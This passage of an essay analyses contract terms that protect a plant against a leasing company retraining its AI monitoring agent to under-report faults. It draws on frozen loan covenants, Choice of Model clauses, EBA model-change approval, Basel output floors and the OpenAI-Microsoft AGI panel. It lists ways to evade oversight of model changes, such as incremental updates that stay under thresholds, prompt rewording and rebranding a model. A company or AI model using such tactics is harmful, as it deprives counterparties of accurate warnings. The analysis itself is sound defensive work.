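The 2020 version counted a reported breach as a false violation if the borrower's shares had beaten the market in that quarter and the one before. Borrowers with frozen-on-request loans were about 20 percent less likely to report such a breach than borrowers with floating terms, and about 21 percent less likely than those with frozen terms. These estimates rest on only 163 false violations in 10,503 observations. For missed violations, Zhu counted the months from a sudden fall of more than 28 percent in the share price, relative to the market, to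 the first reported breach. If there was no breach, the count ran until the loan matured or the data ended. The delay for frozen-on-request loans was roughly 25 percent shorter than under floating terms and 15 percent shorter than under frozen terms.

Both advantages were clearer in the three years after major accounting changes than in the three years before, as one would expect if the terms caused them. But they weakened when the parties wanted different things. One standard let companies report more of their assets and debts at estimated market values. Zhu assumed that borrowers whose estimates were hard to verify would welcome this standard and their lenders would not. Among those borrowers, frozen-on-request terms didn't significantly reduce false violations, though they did among borrowers with reliable estimates. The reduction in false violations also disappeared during the financial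 crisis of 2007 and 2008, when banks had more to gain from a breach.

The evidence is weakest for self-serving updates, where the plant needs it most, because the parties to such an update by definition want different things. It also measures whether covenants gave accurate warnings, not whether one side took advantage of the other. A borrower can abuse the right to freeze, for example by rejecting a standard that would bring hidden debts onto its balance sheet. Zhu argues that the duty to renegotiate in good faith prevents this. Nobody has collected data on who asks for freezes, so the available data can't show whether Zhu is right.

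The rule would be stricter in the monitoring contract than in a loan. Zhu expects lenders to accept some changes that loosen a covenant, because they want accurate figures. If both sides cared only about how tight the covenant was, one of them would reject every change that mattered, and a frozen-on-request rule would work just like a frozen one. Most updates to the leasing company's agent shift costs from one party to the other, so the plant or the company would usually object. The updates that survived would be those like the start-up study, which hurt nobody. This protects the parties well as long as both have the right to object. If only the company could ask for a freeze, it could keep the updates that cut its reports and freeze the rest.

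A party also can't use this right if it doesn't know about the change. Accounting boards publish their proposals. The lease standard appeared as a draft in 2013 and took effect in December 2018, and the parties to a 2016 loan to AT&T agreed in advance to keep the old treatment of leases. The plant gets no such warning when the model is retrained. Its contract would need to require notice of every update, along with the old and new models' outputs for the same month of sensor readings, much as Abbott had to show its figures under both standards.

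Two terms from existing contracts would also help the plant. In Abbott's loan, the old standard applied during the negotiations, so Abbott couldn't gain by prolonging them. A 2010 loan to Signal Peak Energy let either side ask for a freeze before or after a change took effect. A plant that discovered an update six months late could still restore the old reading under such a term.

Renegotiation also costs money. Borrowers may pay up to 1% of a loan to amend it, which is $100,000 on $10 million. Lenders and borrowers can bear that a few times over the life of a loan, but the company could update its agent far more often. Unless the contract limits how often a new version can take effect, the plant may tire of objecting.

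### Choice of Model clauses

In August 2026, Arbel and Hoffman proposed a similar device for omitted or ambiguous contract terms in *Generative Gap Filling*. A "Choice of Model" clause names the AI model whose predictions will help decide what those terms mean. It also specifies the prompts and the model's "harness", which is the tools and outside information it can use. These details matter because the same model can answer differently if it can search the web or if someone rewords the question.

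Contracts already refer to outside texts in this way. Some name the dictionary that controls the meaning of disputed words, and some legal settlements name a particular edition of a diagnostic manual. Arbel and Hoffman think the main benefit of naming the model at signing is that neither side can wait for a dispute and then pick a model that produces the reading it wants.

Their sample clause only partly fixes the version, because it refers to a named model and version "or any successor". They also propose that when a contract names a model without a version, the reference should include later versions by default, and parties who want to freeze the model would have to say so. Courts have sometimes treated industry rules this way when the parties knew that revisions were coming. A leading drafting manual takes the opposite view, that an undated reference means the version in force at signing.

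The default is reasonable if a body with no stake in the contract produces the successor. But if the leasing company trains the model, "any successor" is a floating rule under the company's control. The company can train ten successors, release the one under which it owes least, and point to the clause the plant signed. The plant would then be worse off in court than with no clause, because it would have agreed to the new reading in advance.

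An outside supplier's model isn't completely safe either. When the supplier retires it, there may be several plausible replacements, and whoever chooses among them gains some influence over the result. Arbel and Hoffman tested six models on 119 contracts. All six gave the right answer on 87 and the same wrong answer on two, but at least one model differed from the rest on the other 30, about a quarter of the total. A party that could choose the successor after a dispute arose would have had some influence over the answer on those 30.

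A floating default also weakens one of their arguments. They expect careful parties to run a draft contract through the chosen model before signing, to see how it would fill each gap. If both parties like the prediction, their silence amounts to accepting it. But the plant can accept only a prediction it has seen, so if it signs because model M classifies start-up vibrations as material, it hasn't accepted whatever M′ predicts two years later.

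The parties could agree that a new model replaces the old one only if neither party controls it, or only if it gives the same answers as the old model on an agreed share of borderline reference cases. Ordinary readings would be too easy a test, because even the self-serving update changed very few of them.

### Bargains that depart from custom

Fixing the version doesn't protect the plant if the model misreads the contract from the start. Arbel and Hoffman tested how well people and AI models read contracts by hiding clauses from real ones. They began with three contracts, covering a musician's booking agency, a law firm's fee and a supply of plastic bottles. Readers saw the rest of the contract and a dispute that the hidden clause would have settled, then chose among four outcomes, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Ordinary people chose correctly 55 percent of the time and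 a group of 48 practising lawyers and judges 59 percent, while six AI models averaged 88 percent. On 119 further contracts, most of them from 2026, the models scored 87 percent.

Much of this success came from knowing what such contracts usually contain. The models still scored 68 percent when they were given only a title and the dispute, without the three contracts. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60 percent. Among the 119, the models recovered 93.6 percent of hidden terms that followed the usual legal or market rule but only 59.8 percent of those that reversed it. An AI model sorted the terms into these two groups, so Arbel and Hoffman treat the split as suggestive. All six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which reversed a convention. One licence, for instance, let its holder pass the rights on to anyone without the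 owner's consent.

Suppose that in the compressor trade "material" normally means a fault likely to stop the machine, but the plant bargained for a lower threshold because it was about to dismiss its inspectors. A model that leans towards trade custom may apply the higher threshold, and the company then gets the reading that costs it less without retraining anything. Deals that require one side to make a large special investment are probably more likely than most to contain unusual terms like this. Consulting several models wouldn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

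A frozen model at least makes this bias predictable. The plant can test the model before signing and, if the answers are wrong, write the threshold into the contract or add reference cases that show it. With a floating model, the plant would have to repeat the tests after every release, and by then it would have dismissed its inspectors.

The experiment's headline figure is weaker evidence about contracts written by AI agents. People had negotiated and written down the hidden clauses, so there was a right answer to recover. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that their method assumes human bargaining, in which each term reflects what the parties wanted elsewhere in the deal. If two agents drafted the monitoring contract, a model might fill its gaps fluently without recovering anything the plant or the company intended.

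### What freezing costs

A frozen rule protects the plant most firmly against self-serving updates, and its drawbacks are mostly inconvenience and lost improvements. Reinhart's *Got Leases?*, a law firm's note on the lease standard, warns that a borrower with frozen terms must keep two sets of books, one for its published accounts and one for its lender. The burden seems to affect what borrowers agree to, since Zhu found that companies with longer annual reports were less likely to have frozen-on-request terms.

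The leasing company would similarly have to run two models, a current one to manage repairs and the old one to determine its duties. Running an old model on a few compressors' readings is unlikely to cost much. The company also has to freeze everything that feeds the model, because rewording the prompt or installing less sensitive sensors will make the same model report less without breaking the letter of the clause.

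A frozen model can also become unavailable. If the company owns it, the parties can deposit a copy with someone else at signing, so that the company can't withhold it by claiming to have lost it. If an outside supplier owns it, the supplier may withdraw it during the contract. The parties should name a fallback at the start, so that they don't have to agree on a replacement after the plant has made an investment it can't recover. Reference cases make a good fallback because people can still read the agreed classifications when nobody can run the model.

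The most serious drawback is that freezing a model preserves its mistakes. If JPMorgan had promised a counterparty to keep using the risk model it approved in January 2012, it would have had to keep the model's spreadsheet error too. For the plant, the danger is a fault that the frozen model can't detect. Suppose a new type of bearing starts to crack, and only the company's current model detects the cracks. The company would know that a compressor was about to fail but would have no obligation to report it to the plant.

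A general exception for errors would be risky, because the company could describe any report it disliked as an error of the old model. The parties could instead keep the company's duties under the old model as a minimum, so that it owes a report whenever the old model calls for one or its current model predicts a breakdown. The company could then no longer save money by retraining its agent to report less. It would still have to pay for visits that the start-up study had shown to be useless, unless the plant agreed to give them up, possibly for a fee. The company would also have a new reason not to improve its model, since each additional fault the model could predict would add to the company's duties.

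## Approval, penalties, reputation and outside judges

Naming a governing version protects the plant only if the leasing company loses something by ignoring it. If the contract lets the model change, the plant needs another way to make self-serving updates unprofitable, most directly a penalty. Amounts in this section are in thousands of dollars over the life of the contract, as in the worked example.

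### How large a penalty must be

Let g be the company's gain from a self-serving update, p the chance that the plant detects and proves it, and F everything the company then loses, including any gain it has to return. The update pays whenever g is larger than p·F, so a penalty deters it only if

F > g / p

In the worked example, g is 21. Suppose the plant has a 50 percent chance of noticing the change and then a 60 percent chance of proving what caused it. Then p is 0.3 and the penalty must exceed 70. If p is 0.1, the penalty must exceed 210.

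The company's normal profit on the contract is 20. Even if it had to hand over everything it earned under the new reading, it would lose 41, which is a large enough penalty only if p is above about 51 percent. The profits from a single deal therefore can't supply the penalty.

A large penalty also discourages honest updates, because the plant will sometimes accuse an innocent company. If 5 percent of honest updates lead to a penalty of 70, each one costs the company 3.5 on average, and the company will drop any that would save it less than that. If e is the chance of punishing an honest update and the penalty is just large enough to deter, the expected cost of an honest update is g·e/p. The table applies this formula to three examples. The last uses the test on fifty changed reference cases described earlier, which catches an agent if 70 percent of its changes favour the company.

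| Chance of catching a self-serving update | Chance of punishing an honest one | Penalty needed | Honest updates dropped if worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 70 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 5% | 210 | 10.5 |
| 86% | 3% | 24 | 0.7 |

The start-up study saved the company 9, so the company would still make that update in the first case but not in the second. A better test lowers the penalty the plant needs and lets the company make more of its honest updates.

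But the 3 percent in the last row does not hold when new evidence pushes honest changes in one direction. If 80 percent of those changes favour the company, the same test will flag almost every honest update. Each honest update then has an expected cost of about 24, and the company would have abandoned the start-up study.

### Bonds, damages and future business

The company could deposit the penalty in advance with a third party, as a bond. Williamson (1983) called such pledges "hostages" in *Credible Commitments*, and described credible commitments as reciprocal acts that protect a relationship involving specialised, irreversible investment. The plant has already given a hostage unintentionally, because it can't recover the 40 it spent on integration, so a bond from the company would restore some balance.

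The plant can also learn something about the company from whether it accepts a bond. With a bond of 70 and the error rates in the table's first row, a company expects to lose 3.5 if it makes one honest update and 21, its whole gain from the update, if it makes a self-serving one. A company planning a self-serving update therefore has more reason to refuse the bond.

Bonds are expensive, however. If tying up money costs the company 10 percent over the life of the contract, a bond of 70 costs 7, about a third of its normal profit. A bond of 210 costs 21, which is more than the whole profit. The plant also shouldn't receive the full bond, because it would earn more from a successful accusation than from an honest partner. It could receive its actual loss of 38, with the rest going to someone outside the dispute.

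Ordinary damages need no setup but are usually too small. The threat of having to pay the plant's loss of 38 deters the company from updating only when p is above 21/38, or about 55 percent. The parties can't simply write a larger figure into the contract, because American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum far above a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they may reject an oversized bond for the same reason. If the plant relies on the duty of good faith, it may have to prove a bad motive, which would lower p further.

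Losing future business can cost the company more than losing this contract. Suppose each contract is worth 20 and leads to another with probability d. The company's expected future profit is then 20d/(1 − d), which exceeds 70 if d is above 78 percent and 210 if d is above 91 percent. A company whose many customers talk to each other could lose that much even if this plant never hired it again, and such losses keep firms within Klein's self-enforcing range.

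The agent itself has much less to lose, because the company can retire the model that misread "material" and release a successor under a new name with no record. If customers judge agents by name and a new name costs 5 to establish, the company risks only 5, however much business the old name had attracted. Customers could make new names costly by offering poor terms to every unfamiliar agent, but this would also hurt honest newcomers. The plant would do better to keep records on the company that trains the agent and insist that this company sign the contract instead of a subsidiary with no assets.

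### Asking permission first

A penalty comes after the update, when the plant has already lost money. European bank regulation requires approval of some updates before they take effect. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards for supervisors in the EU, decides which changes to a bank's credit-risk model need approval. Its *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) sorts changes mainly by how much they reduce risk-weighted exposure, and therefore the capital a bank must hold.

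| What the change does | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Lowers the bank's overall credit-risk exposure by at least 1.5%, or the exposure covered by the changed rating system by at least 15% | Obtain permission |
| Lowers the exposure covered by the rating system by at least 5% | Notify the supervisor two months ahead |
| Has a smaller effect, or raises exposure | Report it afterwards, at least once a year |

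Some changes fall into the upper categories regardless of their effect. For example, a bank needs permission to replace a simple linear model with a neural network.

The bank measures the effect by applying the old and new models to the same loans at the same point in time. The numerical thresholds count only reductions, so a bank that makes its model stricter is unlikely to reach them. Similarly, the EBA requires a bank to give notice before it makes its own tests of a model more lenient, but lets it report stricter tests afterwards.

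The plant could adopt the same scheme. With 30 reports a month as the baseline, an update that cut them to 25 or fewer would need permission, and one that cut them to 28 or fewer would need two months' notice. The fall to 12 would have needed permission.

The company could try to reduce its reports in steps. Six updates that each cut reports by 14 percent would bring them from thirty to about twelve without any one reaching the 15 percent threshold. The EBA forbids banks to split a change, and counts simultaneous changes, or changes of the same nature, as one. A bank that makes different kinds of changes months apart may still stay under the threshold each time. The plant can prevent this kind of gradual reduction by measuring every update against the model in force at signing.

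Some of the EBA's categories also depend on words that the bank interprets. A change requires permission if it affects which loans count as in default "in a significant manner", but the bank sets the threshold for "significant", which a supervisor can challenge. A plant that copied the scheme would have to define such words itself, or a dispute over what counts as "material" could become one over what counts as "significant".

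In March 2026, the EBA revised these rules so that fewer changes would need permission. Adding or removing years of data, for instance, now requires permission only if it crosses a numerical threshold. Supervisors had received so many applications that reviews were delaying improvements and, according to the EBA (2026), keeping banks from fixing known deficiencies. The new limits on how far models can reduce required capital made it easier to accept fewer reviews.

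The revision doesn't seem to have taken effect. According to a letter in the Council of the EU's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026), the EBA sent the draft to the European Commission on 30 March. The consultancy KPMG, writing before October, described it as still awaiting EU endorsement, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted it by early December. The older regulation, which remains in force, already contained the numerical thresholds for model changes.

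Unlike a supervisor, who earns nothing by refusing an honest improvement, a plant with a right of approval could demand payment for its consent, much as it could by insisting on an old reading of the terms. To limit this, the parties could let updates take effect after two months unless the plant gives a reason that a neutral expert accepts.

### Using the new model before anyone has checked it

Reviewing every important update takes a lot of work. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, conducted 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, and banks' own requests prompted more than 90 percent of them. The ECB (2026) therefore announced that from 1 October 2026 it would usually let a bank use a changed model soon after the bank submitted a complete application, provided that the bank's internal control staff credibly confirmed that the model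 met the rules. In sensitive cases, the bank would still have to wait.

Until the ECB has investigated on site, the bank can use the new model but gets very little capital relief from it. Its risk weights, which determine how much capital each loan requires, cannot fall below 98 percent of their current level. If a model would reduce a bank's risk-weighted exposure from 100 to 80, the bank must still calculate its capital on 98. KPMG warns that a later investigation could force a bank to reverse the change.

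A temporary floor makes delay costly for the company, which gains almost nothing until someone approves the update and so has a reason to provide good evidence quickly. Under an ordinary penalty, the company keeps its gain until the plant proves abuse. If JPMorgan had applied such a floor to its internal risk limit in January 2012, the new model would have lowered measured risk from $132 million to only about $129 million, still far above the $95 million limit. The bank might then have found the spreadsheet error before the traders used the extra allowance.

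A similar clause for the plant would let the company use its new model for its own repairs immediately, but its reporting duty could fall by at most 2 percent. In the worked example, dropping eighteen of thirty reports saved the company 15. At that rate, a 2 percent reduction would save 0.5, and a penalty of 5 would deter the company even if the plant had only a 10 percent chance of catching it.

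### A permanent floor

The output floor in the Basel III rules sets a lasting limit on how far a bank can reduce its capital by using its own models. Regulators calculate the bank's risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with standard weights that regulators set for everyone. The bank has to use

max(its own figure, 0.725 × the standard figure)

Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, explain the output floor with an example from the Basel Committee, which sets the international rules. A bank's models produce a figure of 76, and the standard weights produce 140. The bank must use 101.5, which is 72.5 percent of 140. If it has to hold 8 percent of that figure in capital, its requirement rises from 6.08 to 8.12. Further retraining can't lower the requirement, because the bank doesn't control the standard weights.

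The EU is phasing in the floor, which is 55 percent in 2026 and reaches 72.5 percent in 2030. At 55 percent, this bank's minimum would be 77, barely above its own figure.

Arnal and Lannoo argue that reviewing models one by one isn't enough. Between 2016 and 2021, an ECB review produced over 5,000 findings and raised banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, yet large differences between banks remained. An earlier Basel study found that average risk weights for home loans ranged from 5 to 80 percent. Some of that range reflected real differences in risk, but supervisors couldn't easily tell how much.

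The plant and the company could base a floor on a simple rule, such as a report for every vibration above a stated strength. If that rule would produce thirty reports a month, a 72.5 percent floor would require at least 22. The company could drop only eight reports instead of eighteen, saving 6.7 instead of 15. If the contract also listed exactly which data the company could access, its total gain from a self-serving update would fall from 21 to 6.7. At a 30 percent chance of detection, the penalty needed would fall from 70 to 22.

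The floor also limits honest updates, and the company would get less than half the benefit of the start-up study. Basel's floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, not separately to each type of risk. A similar floor on total reports could leave the plant badly exposed, because the company could meet its minimum with 22 reports of easily repaired vibrations and stay silent about the faults that are expensive to fix. The plant would need separate minimums for its most dangerous types of fault.

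Banks are now trying to get the European floor relaxed. The Star's *Europe rethinks capital rules after US retreat* (2026) reports that the Commission promised "clear proposals" to reform it, partly because many European businesses have no credit rating and depend on bank loans. The United States has said it won't adopt the floor, but Arnal and Lannoo point out that the American proposal would also remove most internal models for credit risk, leaving much less for a floor to limit. Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*, reports that France's regulator wants permanent changes and that supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting. In November, Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, compared options and found that making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the biggest reduction by 2033.

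A private contract is harder to change in this way because the plant has to agree. But the company may press for agreement after the plant has dismissed its inspectors, when the plant could lose the whole service by refusing.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Even with a floor, the parties may disagree about particular vibrations. Courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, since that party could have made it clearer. The parties could agree to a similar rule against whoever controls the model. Under that rule, the company would still owe the report if the old and new models give different results and the evidence doesn't settle which is right.

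The European Banking Authority requires a bank that is unsure how to classify a model change to choose the strictest category that might apply.

Such a rule gives the company a reason to collect better evidence. Suppose the parties agree that start-up vibrations are harmless if fewer than 5 percent of the affected machines have damage. If the company opens forty machines and finds no damage, some doubt remains, because a true rate of 5 percent would produce that result about 13 percent of the time. If it opens 400 and finds damage in four, a true rate of 5 percent is no longer plausible, and the company is released from the duty. The plant can't run this study, so it makes sense for the company to stay bound while doubt remains. The company will presumably charge more for the service in return.

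Someone still has to decide whether doubt remains before the rule can be applied. The company will tend to think its evidence is sufficient, and the plant will tend to disagree. An outside interpreter can settle the point if neither party controls the appointment or supplies all the evidence. The interpreter should also be able to run the old model on the disputed cases.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

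OpenAI and Microsoft once gave an outside panel the job of deciding whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a vague term. From 2019, their partnership depended partly on this question, because Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a later press report that the two companies had privately defined it as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

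OpenAI built the systems in question and had an interest in whether they counted as AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

The arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms under which OpenAI would share revenue with it through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. The panel apparently never had a declaration to verify, so the episode provides no evidence about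 how well such a panel would decide.

The panel's design would have suited Microsoft better than it would suit the plant. Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI made a declaration, and the panel would review any declaration. The plant loses when the company's agent reports nothing, and a panel that could act only on the agent's reports would miss those cases. The plant itself therefore needs the right to bring cases to the panel.

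The new terms replaced a disputed concept with dates and a maximum sum, which neither company can reinterpret by changing its view of AGI. But the payments no longer depend on the event the original bargain was about. Two firms of this size could renegotiate while each still needed the other. The plant, by contrast, would be bargaining after it had spent its 40 and the company had already updated.

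### Paying for breakdowns

Damages for bad faith and bonds that the company forfeits for a biased update require proof of why the company changed its model. Approval thresholds, floors and a rule about doubt don't require this proof, because they depend only on how much the duty shrinks and what evidence supports the change. The parties can also tie payment to what happens to the machines.

Suppose the company must compensate the plant for every breakdown its agent failed to predict, whatever the reason. In the worked example, the narrower reporting duty saved the company 15 and cost the plant 30. If all of that loss came from breakdowns, the company would have to pay 30 to save 15, so it would keep the old reading. After the start-up study, it could stop reporting harmless vibrations without causing any breakdowns, and would keep its saving of 9. The payment therefore discourages the first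 update but not the second, and nobody has to judge the company's motives. A court is also much less likely to reject the payment as a penalty, because it equals the plant's actual loss.

Full compensation would give the plant less reason to look after its machines. But the company loses from the self-serving update as long as it pays more than half of each loss, so the plant could bear a third and still have a reason to take care.

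Like the penalties in Colliard's theory of banks, the payment is less reliable for rare disasters. A company that expects to earn 20 from the contract may be unable to pay for a $1 million breakdown, and if a loss would already bankrupt it, it has little reason to worry about a larger one. The plant could require the company to carry insurance. The insurer would have a reason to examine each update, because it would pay for the faults the agent missed.
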